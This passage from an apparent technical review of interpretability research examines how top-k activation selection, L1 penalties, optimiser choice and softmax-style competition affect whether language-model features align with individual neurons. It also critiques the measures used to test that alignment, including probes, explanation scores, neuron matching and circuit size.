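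The spotlight detects whole activation vectors, though, and a vector lies near an axis only if one neuron dominates it. If two equally strong features are active, each on its own neuron, the activation vector is 45° from both axes. The spotlight detects it halfway between them, so the layer's activations seem to lie away from the axes even though each feature is aligned with one. With eight such features active, the vector is at least 60° from every direction the spotlight can take, so it always falls outside a 26° cone. The method suits layers where about one feature is active at a time, but it can miss perfect alignment in others.

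### Matching neurons between networks

If training favours particular axes, separately trained networks may learn similar neurons in a different order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Convergent Learning* by pairing neurons one to one across networks. They also looked for groups of neurons that matched groups in another network.

The most common similarity measures can't show whether features align with neurons, because they ignore rotations. Some compare the distances between inputs' activations in each network, which rotation doesn't change. Others rotate one network's activations to fit the other's before comparing them. In the linear cat-and-dog network, such a measure shows no difference between the original and rotated versions. If we can only reorder the neurons, the best match over the three non-empty pictures still leaves a total squared difference of 80, compared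 with a total squared activation of 100.

One-to-one matching fails when the networks have different widths. A simple alternative pairs each neuron with the most similar neuron in the other network and allows neurons there to be reused, but this inflates similarity scores for wide layers. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example with two three-neuron networks, X and Y, and a six-neuron network, Z. Under the simple rule, X and Y are each perfectly similar to Z but have zero similarity to each other.

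Khosla and Williams propose soft matching, which allows one neuron to be divided among several partners. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other, the score is

s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼrᵢⱼ,

where the entries of P are non-negative, each row sums to 1/N₁, each column sums to 1/N₂, and N₁ and N₂ are the widths. Every neuron in both networks therefore counts, including those with no good partner. In the example, Z scores 0.5 with X and 0.5 with Y.

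They then gradually rotated one network from its own axes to random ones and measured how its score with another network changed. In image classifiers, the score was highest on the original axes and fell as the rotation increased. This held across different random starts, two architectures and different training data, in both early and late layers.

Brown and colleagues found that two trained networks mostly matched each other less well than two untrained ones. This finding and the previous one can both be true because the two papers use different baselines. A trained network can match another better on its own neuron axes than on random axes and still match it badly in absolute terms. In that case, the neuron axes are privileged but differ from run to run.

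Brown and colleagues also show how an indirect measure of matching can mislead. Earlier researchers had reordered one network's neurons to fit another's and then averaged the two networks' weights. The averaged network performed better when the networks were wider, which suggested that their neurons were more alike. Brown and colleagues found that wider networks also tolerated averaging better without any reordering, and even tolerated averaging with a random network, so the improvement came largely from robustness to noise. Copying the first two blocks of one network into another and freezing them did make the networks' later neurons more alike, so matching can reflect a shared starting point as well as the task.

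Chance can also inflate a match. With 100 inputs, the best match among 1,000 unrelated neurons will typically have a correlation of about 0.32 with any given neuron. Choosing partners on one set of inputs and computing the correlations on another avoids this. If the layer is linear with an L1 penalty, or if top-k selects by magnitude, the signs of the neurons are arbitrary, so the matching should use absolute correlations.

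De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, took both precautions when comparing the residual streams of 12 language models. Against a reference model, the average correlation of the best-matched neurons was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was tiny but appeared in all 12 pairs. It averaged 0.014 between trained networks and a statistically insignificant 0.003 between untrained ones, so most of it comes from training.

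None of these matches proves that a neuron represents a recognisable feature, since two networks could put the same odd mixture on corresponding neurons. It is also unclear how much the axes matter for performance. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image classifiers either to match a reference network's axes or to avoid matching them. The classifiers trained to match were more accurate for every layer tested. However, the soft-matching score used in training also depends on the geometry of the whole layer, so training to lower it may have damaged more than the axes.

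### Probes on one neuron and on all of them

When inputs have labels, a probe can test for a particular feature. A full linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of all the neurons, while a one-neuron probe uses only the best neuron. If the full probe's training doesn't favour any axes, rotating the layer leaves its accuracy unchanged, because its weights can rotate too. High accuracy on the full probe therefore shows that the layer represents the feature, and the gap in accuracy between the two probes indicates how far the feature is spread over neurons.

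Accuracy can overstate how well a feature aligns with a single neuron. Neither feature is neuron-aligned in the rotated cat-and-dog network, but before any ReLU, the first neuron is above 3.5 exactly when a picture contains a dog, and the second is below −0.5 exactly when it contains a cat, so both one-neuron probes are perfectly accurate. Correlation is lower in the rotated network than in the original. If cats and dogs appear independently, each in half of the pictures, the best neuron for either animal has a correlation of 0.8 with its label in the rotated network and 1 in the original.

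De Varda and colleagues measured correlations of this kind for features of word endings, grammar and word meaning. For each of five sets of features, the best single neuron scored on average 0.018 to 0.054 higher on the original axes than on randomly rotated ones. They also searched for the rotation that gave the highest score on held-out inputs, and it scored much higher than the original axes for every model. Reporting only one of these comparisons would be misleading, because the original axes are better than random but far from ideal.

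A high score on a one-neuron probe is weak evidence of monosemanticity, because the neuron that best detects dogs may also respond to ten unrelated things. A low score can also be misleading, since separate neurons for poodles, terriers and spaniels may all be monosemantic even though none detects dogs in general. Wide layers also have an advantage over narrow ones because the probe can choose from more neurons.

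### The index for known features

In a toy model, the experimenter can activate one feature at a time and measure every neuron's response. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* uses this to define an index for neuron i,

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / (δ + Σⱼ max(0, hᵢ(Fⱼ))),

where hᵢ(Fⱼ) is the neuron's activation when only feature j is present, at strength 1, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1. If it responds with 5 to a cat and 2 to a dog, it scores 5/7, or 0.71. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic when its index exceeds 0.999.

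The sum in the index leaves out negative responses, which makes no difference after a ReLU but does in a linear layer. In Lecomte's network, a neuron with activation 1 for one feature and −1 for another gets the maximum score of 1. The index can also be too low. If a neuron responds with 1 to one feature and with 0.01 to each of 511 others, it scores only 0.16, even though a small threshold would remove all the unwanted responses. A dead neuron scores 0, so the share of monosemantic neurons depends on whether the count includes dead ones. The index is computed separately for each neuron, so two neurons that respond only to the same feature both score 1, although that feature lies between their axes.

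The same paper's toy models, which had 512 features and 1,024 neurons, reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Higher learning rates produced more of them. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. If sparse and dense networks are trained at different learning rates, a difference in their number of monosemantic neurons could therefore be due to the learning rate rather than sparsity.

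### Explanation scores and circuit size

An explanation score measures, by accuracy or correlation, how well a language model's short description of a neuron predicts the neuron's activations on new text. This is the most practical test of monosemanticity for large networks because nobody has to list the features in advance.

The score depends heavily on the choice of test examples. If a neuron is active on 0.1% of tokens, predicting that it is never active is 99.9% accurate, so a fair test needs equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Even then, if a neuron responds equally often to two unrelated features, a description of only one can score 0.75, because it correctly classifies half of the active examples and all of the inactive ones. If the active examples come only from the neuron's highest activations, they may all contain the same feature, and a description of that feature alone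 can score 1.

Random inactive examples also make overly broad descriptions look accurate. The description "animals" will score well for a neuron that responds only to dogs, because few random texts mention other animals. This favours rarely active neurons, because texts that fit their descriptions are easier to tell apart from random text, so it can exaggerate the benefit of top-k. Inactive examples on closely related subjects make the test stricter.

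Circuit size is the number of neurons a network needs for a task. The experimenter removes neurons, usually by setting them to zero or to their average activation, and looks for the smallest set that still performs well enough. If the features that matter for the task lie on single neurons, the circuit should be small. De Varda and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues (2026) in which circuits traced through ordinary MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. Small circuits can therefore occur without a sparsity term.

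A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons, since a neuron counts only once toward the circuit's size even if it also serves ten other tasks. A network that has learned only a crude rule for a task may need fewer neurons than one that has learned it properly, so comparing the circuit sizes of two networks makes sense only if both perform the task equally well.

### Sparsity that top-k creates by itself

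Top-k selection improves some measures of alignment without changing what the neurons represent. In an untrained layer whose activations are independent Gaussians, the kurtosis is 3 on every axis. Keeping only the top 5% of activations by magnitude raises the kurtosis on the neuron axes to about 22, and a random rotation after selection lowers it to about 3 again. Comparison with the rotated control therefore makes the neurons seem special, even though the layer has learned nothing.

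Entropy has the same problem. If pᵢ is neuron i's share of the total absolute activation, the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ measures how evenly the activation is spread over the layer. With 8 active neurons it can't exceed ln 8, or about 2.1, but in a dense layer of 8,192 neurons it can reach 9.0. Limiting the number of active neurons also shrinks circuits automatically. The main model of Korznikov and colleagues has five layers, each with at most 8 active neurons, so no more than 40 neurons can be active on any one token, and setting the others to zero on that token changes nothing.

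A better control rotates the activations before selection, then applies the same top-k rule. In the untrained layer, both versions have a kurtosis of about 22, so the false effect disappears. In a trained layer whose features align with its neurons, the rotated version should do worse on probes and explanation scores, because selection then acts on mixtures of features. The same procedure works for an ordinary ReLU layer if the rotation comes before the ReLU. Measuring the original activations before selection also shows whether features were already close to the axes.

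### Words that look like several concepts

Scores based on text can count a neuron as polysemantic because a word it responds to has several meanings. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and about rivers may just be detecting the word. To separate the effects of word and meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations overlapped more when sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they shared a meaning expressed in different words. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

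For GPT-2 neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form rather than expressing different concepts. This figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words. Correcting for shared word forms reclassified only 6.5% to about 10% of the flagged neurons, so word forms inflate polysemanticity scores but don't explain most polysemantic neurons.

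A neuron that responds to "bank" in both its financial and river senses is monosemantic only if word forms count as features. That choice could affect a comparison between sparse and dense networks. If sparsity turned mixed neurons into detectors of single words, a score based on meanings would not show the improvement, while an explanation score could reflect it fully. Testing neurons separately on unrelated words and on different senses of one word would show whether sparsity had separated words, senses or both.

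Automated descriptions can also hide word detectors. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a sparse-autoencoder feature that was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It was active on 47.5% of their inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "win".

### Axes that Adam prefers

Adam can favour some axes without any sparsity term, because it rescales each weight's update separately. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 3), Adam's first step changes both by almost the same amount, so the update points along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam changes only the first weight, and after undoing the rotation the update points along (0.8, 0.6). Ordinary gradient descent moves along (4, 3) in both cases. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*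 makes the general point that rotating a network's parameters, training it and undoing the rotation gives the same model with ordinary gradient descent, but a different one with Adam.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the special axes of the residual stream to the Adam optimizer. They also trained transformers with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers that use it. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. Kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the residual stream but far higher on the rotated axes where the layers did their computation. In another model, every read and write used a different rotation, and the extreme values almost vanished. Both models performed about as well as the one without rotations.

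A similar experiment could separate the effect of Adam from that of top-k. The hidden layer would compute W₂RᵀT(RW₁x), where T is the selection step and R is a fixed random rotation. Adam would then update the weights in their original axes, while T selected in the rotated axes. The likely cause of alignment would be selection if features aligned with the rotated axes, or Adam if they aligned with the original ones.

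### What a convincing comparison needs

A sparse network should be compared with two dense networks, one with the same width and one with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and values of k, and the loss fell as either the width or the share of active neurons increased. A dense network of the same width will therefore usually have a lower loss than the sparse one. It may also represent more features, which leaves more features to divide among the same number of neurons. A second dense network can match the sparse network's loss if it is narrower or trained for less time. But a narrower network has fewer neurons to divide its features among, so the comparison at equal width is still necessary. If the sparse network's features are more aligned with its neurons than those of either dense network, neither its width nor its higher loss explains the difference.

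All the networks should use the same data, optimiser and learning rate, and each should have a rotated control in which the rotation comes before the nonlinear function. The effect of sparsity is then

(sparse, original − sparse, rotated) − (dense, original − dense, rotated).

Subtracting the dense network's gap removes the part that ReLU and Adam would have produced anyway. Studies should still report all four values, since the difference can be hard to interpret when one of the scores is near its maximum. They should also report the number of dead neurons, because dead neurons reduce the sparse network's effective width.

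Each kind of network also needs to be trained with several random seeds. Neurons from one training run share the same starting weights and history, so even a layer with 8,192 of them can't be used to estimate how much the result varies between runs. De Varda and colleagues therefore treat the whole model as the unit in their statistical tests.

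## Language models trained with top-k activations

Comparing a top-k language model with a "dense" one requires some care, because dense models are often sparse already. About half of the ReLU neurons in a transformer's MLP layers output zero before training, and training usually raises that share. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured this in T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. After training, an average of 2.7% of the neurons in a layer, or about 83, were nonzero on a given token, although the training objective had no sparsity term. In the first layer, about 93.5% of the neurons were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and none were dead.

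Li and colleagues also trained some image classifiers on random labels and other classifiers on images of random pixels. In every layer of these networks too, fewer than 10% of neurons were active, so this sparsity is not evidence that the network has learned meaningful features.

They suggest that the cause lies in the first steps of training. Suppose the output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ its outgoing weights, and the loss is half the squared distance between the output and a target y. The derivative of the loss with respect to a positive activation aᵢ is

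(Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ − y) · vᵢ.

The outgoing weights start out random, with mean zero and no correlation between neurons. Averaging over them removes y and every other neuron from the expression, leaving aᵢ times the average squared length of vᵢ. This is positive for every active neuron, so gradient descent initially lowers their activations. In effect, each neuron adds noise to the output at first, so lowering its activation reduces the loss. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy. The argument no longer applies once training has made the outgoing weights depend on the targets.

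Li and colleagues then added top-k selection after the ReLU, mainly to save computation. T5 came close to its usual accuracy with k = 64, and the image classifier did so with k = 256. The ReLU alone had already left similar numbers of neurons active, averaging 83 in T5-Base and 194 in the image classifier. Top-k selection therefore mainly affected inputs with unusually many active neurons, and it would have added little pressure for features to align with neurons.

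Top-k selection reduced the time to generate a token by only about 10% in the largest T5, because current hardware handles irregular sparsity badly. Robustness to label noise improved more. When 80% of the training labels were random, an image classifier with k = 128 reached 30.8% accuracy, compared with 25.4% without top-k selection. These results measure performance and don't show what the neurons responded to.

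### The design and cost of the Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues used much stronger selection, with the aim of making neurons interpretable. Their Sparse Transformer has five layers, and each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

The input x has 256 coordinates, and the number of neurons is 256 times a width multiplier M. The grid has 35 models, one for each combination of seven widths (M = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and five selection settings (k = 8, 16, 32 and 64, and no selection). Every model used the same random seed and saw about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, in the same order. The grid therefore isolates the effects of width and selection well, but it can't show how much the results would vary between runs.

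A simple formula fits the final validation loss:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015).

Doubling the width lowers the predicted loss by 2.6%, and doubling k lowers it by 1.0%. Reducing k from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide offsets that increase. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that very sparse language models may not have to sacrifice performance.

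The formula explains 94% of the variance in loss across the grid, but it is less precise about the effect of k. For the main model, with M = 32 and k = 8, it predicts a loss of about 1.44, while the measured loss was 1.466. This error is more than half the predicted difference in loss between k = 64 and k = 8. The fit also included the seven dense models, and the paper doesn't state what value of k they were given. The formula can't hold at every scale, because it predicts that loss falls towards zero as width grows, and no model can predict text perfectly.

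Dead neurons also limit the benefit of extra width. At k = 8, doubling the width to 16,384 neurons increased the number of live neurons by only about 60%, so Korznikov and colleagues chose the narrower model for their main experiments.

A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer reaches the same loss as the main model. Top-k selection therefore required layers eight times as wide, with about 21 million MLP weights instead of 2.6 million. That increase is manageable in a model this small, and sparse computation could save some of the extra work in a larger one.

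### What its neurons respond to

To compute the explanation scores, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the texts that most activated it, then tested the description on 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Explanation score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
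| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as top-k | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as top-k | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Top-k, k = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Comparisons with two dense models, one with the same loss and one with the same width, rule out the simplest alternative explanations. Extra width seems to help a little, but it accounts for only a small part of the top-k model's improvement over the dense model with the same loss. On a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, the top-k model scores 73% and the dense model of the same width scores 33%. The intervals are far from overlapping, although they reflect only the choice of neurons within one training run, not variation between runs.

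The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the lesson at the end of a story, and a third to the word "from" in phrases like "tired from playing".

Their published examples also include weaker activations, which are less consistent. One neuron responds most strongly to the colon or dash after phrases such as "they saw something beautiful", just before the story reveals the object. At half its peak activation, it responds to the "a" that introduces a strange object, but also to "day" in "Earlier that day". At a tenth of its peak, it responds to "that" in "she heard that" and to "It" in "It was foolish". But the neuron for lessons still responds to "learned that" at a tenth of its peak. So some neurons have one meaning over their whole range, while others have a clear meaning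 only when strongly active.

The scoring method may also favour top-k. With 8 of 8,192 neurons active, an average neuron is active on about one token in a thousand, so all its activations fall in a range that would count as its very strongest in a dense model. A dense neuron may be active on several per cent of tokens, and many of its test examples will come from weaker activations, which tend to be more mixed. Top-k selection removes these weak responses, which could explain some of the gap between 0.667 and 0.866 even if training put the same features on the neurons in both networks.

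This would still be a real gain in interpretability, since the removed responses no longer affect the output. But it would not show that selection had changed which directions the network uses. To test whether it had, one could give each neuron in the dense model a cutoff that leaves it active on one token in a thousand, then score the neuron again.

The study also lacks a rotated control, which would apply the rotation to V_in x. Because x has only 256 coordinates, each rotated axis would in effect measure the layer's input along a random direction and respond only to the tokens furthest along it. Such tokens can look interpretable even when the direction is random, so the rotated axes might score well above 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, so anyone could run both tests without training a new network.

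The size of the gap makes it unlikely that the scoring method explains all of it, but nobody has measured its share.

### Circuits in the Sparse Transformer

Korznikov and colleagues next looked for small sets of neurons that could produce individual predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to "eat". They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a set that could preserve it when all other MLP neurons were set to zero. Eleven neurons preserved 96% of the original probability. Some respond to single words such as "for" and "something", some to a character's hunger, and some directly promote "eat".

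Zeroing these eleven neurons in the full model cut the probability to about a fifth of its original value, while zeroing eleven random neurons had almost no effect. The researchers also set the hunger neuron to −5 times its usual activation, which made "eat" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. This test is less natural, since the ReLU never produces negative activations.

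They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. Of the 16 circuits, 15 preserved at least 95% of the original probability with no more than 50 neurons, and the median size was 12. Removing the circuit had very different effects from one prompt to another:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed to preserve 95% | Share of the probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 20% |
| cry | 15 | 1% |
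| treasure | 12 | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 91% |
| door | 49 | 2% |

For "mirror", three neurons are enough to produce the prediction, but the prediction barely changes without them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways. Other neurons may carry the same information, in which case the relevant feature isn't confined to one neuron. The attention layers, which the procedure leaves intact, may also contribute much of the prediction.

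The circuits are small partly because top-k leaves few neurons active. At most 40 MLP neurons are active per token, so the ten-word "eat" prompt involves about 400 activations if each word is one token. Choosing 11 neurons from these is still a large reduction. The study reports no circuits from the dense models, so it is unclear how much of the circuits' small size is due to top-k. Running the same search on the dense models with 1,024 and 8,192 neurons would settle this.

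### Selection on the hidden state

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi and colleagues instead applied top-k selection to the hidden state that each layer passes to the next, keeping 64 of its 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates. Their models are based on the Llama architecture and have up to 24 layers, the last two of which remain dense. A neuron here is a coordinate of the residual stream, whose axes are nearly arbitrary in an ordinary transformer, so the design tests whether selection can create a meaningful basis.

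The dense model is a weak baseline because its coordinates have no per-neuron nonlinearity, so there is little reason to expect them to be interpretable. The top-k models apply both top-k selection and a nonlinearity such as ReLU to the hidden state. A fairer control would apply the same nonlinearity without selection.

Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each neuron's activation spreads over the vocabulary. For each neuron, they averaged its activation on every token type, scaled the averages to sum to 1, and computed their entropy. In 24-layer models, this token entropy was about 6 to 7 in the sparse layers. In the dense model, it was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers, dropped sharply in the middle layers, and rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 6.5 corresponds to an even spread over about 670 token types, and 9.4 to about 12,000 of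 the 32,000 in the vocabulary.

Selection by itself lowers this entropy somewhat, and the entropy rises sharply in the last two layers, which have no selection. The formula also requires non-negative averages, but the averages of a dense hidden state can be negative, and the paper doesn't say how to handle those.

A second measure, semantic entropy, fell from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. It measures how widely similarity varies across pairs of tokens that strongly activate a neuron. A low value is meant to show that the tokens are related, but the value would also be low if every pair were equally unrelated, because the similarities would be nearly identical. Semantic entropy also tends to fall when fewer tokens pass the activation threshold, which selection makes more likely.

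Changes during training are better evidence. The lowest entropies in the sparse layers fell during training, even though k stayed fixed. Takahashi and colleagues phased selection in over the first 20% of training, so any later fall must come from what the network learned. They also followed coordinate 894, which responded to the word "work" only in the lower layers early in training and in nearly all layers later. One would expect a feature to keep the same coordinate through many layers if selection had given the whole residual stream a common basis.

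Increasing this coordinate's activation at every position made the model write about power plants and engines, and increasing another filled the text with number words. The coordinates therefore influence the output as expected, but this doesn't show that neuron axes are better than other directions, because adding a vector along a feature's direction can steer a model whether or not that direction lies on a neuron axis. Takahashi and colleagues chose neurons with low semantic entropy for these examples, and they did not compare either the steering results or the entropy measurements with those for rotated directions.

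### The cost of selection on the hidden state

Takahashi and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance". The table below compares their largest top-k model with three dense models. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
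|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, width 2,048, 24 layers | 9.33 | 64.06 | 37.49 | 38.81 |
| Top-k, width 2,048, 24 layers | 11.63 | 32.62 | 27.90 | 35.11 |
| Dense, width 2,048, 8 layers | 11.22 | 58.08 | 32.76 | 31.88 |
| Dense, width 1,024, 24 layers | 11.76 | 56.27 | 32.11 | 31.61 |

ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Guessing gives about 25% on both, so the top-k model loses about four fifths of the dense model's advantage over chance. It also has a higher perplexity than a dense model with a third as many layers. It does about as well as the dense model on LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, and on two other multiple-choice tests where all the models are close to chance.

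The dense model in the last row is nearly a loss-matched control. It has almost the same perplexity as the top-k model, but it scores 56% on ARC-Easy, while the top-k model scores 33%. Matching two models on loss therefore doesn't guarantee that they have learned the same things, and a network that represents fewer features could have more interpretable neurons for that reason alone. The comparison in the Sparse Transformer has the same weakness in principle, although its training data are much simpler.

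In a further experiment with an 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity rose from 14.67 in the dense version to 15.81 with k = 512 and 16.13 with k = 64. Most of this increase was already present at k = 512, which keeps half of the coordinates. Discarding the lower half of the values, which removes most of the negative ones, seems to matter more than the exact value of k.

The position of the selection step probably matters too. In the Sparse Transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP layer, so selection there removes only part of that layer's contribution. Selection on the hidden state can remove information that later layers need. Perplexity was 19.40 with selection in all eight layers, and keeping the last two layers dense lowered it considerably.

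Increasing the width also lowered perplexity, to 10.16 for an 8-layer top-k model of width 4,096 with k still at 64. Doubling the width again brought no further improvement.

### Top-k combined with sparse weights

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues have the most detailed circuits of any models in this section, but they are weak evidence about top-k. They are trained on Python code, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The mild magnitude selection described earlier is applied wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes, or writes back to it, but not to the residual stream itself.

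Gao and colleagues chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with everything else fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss. This comparison varies weight sparsity, so the difference in circuit size can't be attributed to top-k.

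Sparse weights can privilege a basis even when nothing constrains the activations. If a weight matrix has one nonzero entry in a thousand, rotating its input or output generally fills in the zeros, which violates the sparsity constraint. Gao and colleagues also found that making the weights sparser raised the kurtosis of the residual stream, which has no top-k selection. Part of the activation sparsity in these models therefore comes from the sparse weights.

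Gao and colleagues varied k, the number of values kept active, and found that a moderate amount of selection worked best. They also found that models with sparse weights could keep more values active before their features became polysemantic. This suggests that the best k depends on what else favours the neuron axes, so a value that works in a weight-sparse model may not suit one with ordinary weights.

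The circuit for closing strings shows how selecting activations by magnitude differs from selecting them by value. One channel is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark and indicates that a string has begun. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign distinguishes the two, which selection by value after a ReLU would not allow. The second channel resembles the benign collisions in Lecomte's autoencoder, except that its two features are related and the channel is easy to describe.

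Gao and colleagues found some channels that had exactly one meaning across the whole training distribution and others that did not. On harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also served other purposes, though less so than in dense models. Their circuit comparison has no rotated control. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

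### Descriptions of single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested the same kind of model more strictly. They removed one nonzero weight at a time, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program describing the affected contexts. A program passed if restoring the weight only where the program applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

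| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, SimpleStories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, SimpleStories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two SimpleStories models have the same architecture and training data, so they are the best comparison. The sparse model has 1.6 times as many interpretable weights as the dense one on the original text and more than six times as many on new text. The descriptions of dense weights mostly captured chance patterns in the original sample. Repeating the test on several new samples would also be useful when scoring explanations of neurons, since a single sample can inflate a dense model's scores in the same way.

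These results concern weights, and like the 16-fold difference in circuit size, they don't isolate the effect of top-k. One neuron in the Python model responds mainly to numbers, and "detects digits" would describe it well. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that its nine nonzero incoming weights had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. An explanation score could therefore rate this neuron as monosemantic even though it combines several narrower features.

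## Networks trained with L1 penalties or soft competition

The number of active neurons depends on training when a network uses an L1 penalty or soft competition, in which strong neurons reduce the activations of weaker ones without setting them to zero. Small networks whose features were chosen by the experimenters give the clearest evidence of how much the course of training matters.

### Equal loss with different neurons

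The networks in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* are trained to recover 512 known features from 64 numbers. Each feature is present with probability 1/64, at a strength between 0 and 1, so an input contains eight features on average. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 strengths into the 64 numbers. A layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024 of them, takes these numbers as input, and a linear layer then estimates all 512 strengths. The loss is the squared error.

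These networks reached the same loss at different learning rates, but higher rates produced more monosemantic neurons. The path of training, rather than the task, therefore determined the basis.

The researchers weakly believe that no path of equally low loss connects these solutions, because the number of monosemantic neurons would otherwise have kept changing after the loss levelled off. In a linear layer, by contrast, the equal-loss rotations form a continuous family, so even a weak L1 penalty can gradually turn the layer towards the rotation with the smallest penalty. If barriers separate the solutions, a weak L1 penalty added late in training may change very little.

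In another task, the network had to compute the absolute difference between two sets of features. The more monosemantic networks had lower losses there, so equal loss is not a general rule. Training does not always reach this better basis, since some runs still ended in polysemantic solutions. Monosemantic neurons became rare when inputs contained too many features, and almost none remained once an average input contained about twice as many features as the network had input dimensions.

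### Negative biases and L1

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, and the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. A rough calculation shows why. If the random matrix gives every feature a direction of length 1, two such directions typically have an inner product of about 1/√64, or 0.125. When eight features are present, a neuron aligned with an absent feature receives interference of about √(8 × ⅓ × 1/64), or 0.20. A negative bias can remove most of this interference from a neuron that responds to one feature, but in a neuron that mixes many features it would also remove useful signal.

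The trained networks that were examined behaved this way. Their monosemantic neurons ignored a feature until its strength reached about 0.4. When features were four times rarer, the calculated interference fell to 0.10 and the observed cutoff fell to about 0.3.

The researchers then tried starting all the biases near −1. This initially silenced every neuron, which prevented learning, so they applied weight decay to the biases to move them towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested.

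This method worked about as well as the best L1 penalty in a comparison that used 1,024 neurons and a learning rate of 0.005. The penalised networks started with an average bias of zero according to the text, but −1 according to the table of settings. If the table is right, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of L1. The table also lists the penalty strength only as "variable".

It makes sense that an L1 penalty and a negative starting bias have similar effects, since the penalty also lowers biases. A small increase in a ReLU neuron's bias raises its activation by the same amount on every input where it is active. An L1 penalty of strength λ therefore pushes each bias down with a force of λ times the fraction of inputs that activate the neuron, so the neurons that are active most often are pushed hardest. Unlike a negative starting bias, the penalty keeps acting until the end of training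 and also shrinks the weights.

Even the most monosemantic networks had some polysemantic neurons: 33 in the network with 32 inputs, 65 with 64 inputs and 130 with 128. Positive biases kept these neurons' activations above zero, so together they computed an almost linear function, which slightly raised the estimate for each feature. The choice of axes hardly matters within such a group, just as in a top-k layer that adds a large constant to k of its neurons. An L1 penalty should discourage these neurons because they are active on nearly every input, but the analysis covers only networks trained without one.

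### Softmax as lateral inhibition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, built competition into the activation function of language models with up to about 50 billion parameters. They replaced GELU with

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The function multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share, and the shares add up to 1. Raising one neuron's value therefore lowers every other neuron's share, which is a form of lateral inhibition. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02).

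SoLU also favours the neuron axes. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, so a rotation can turn one into the other. SoLU turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95% of its length, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps only 25%.

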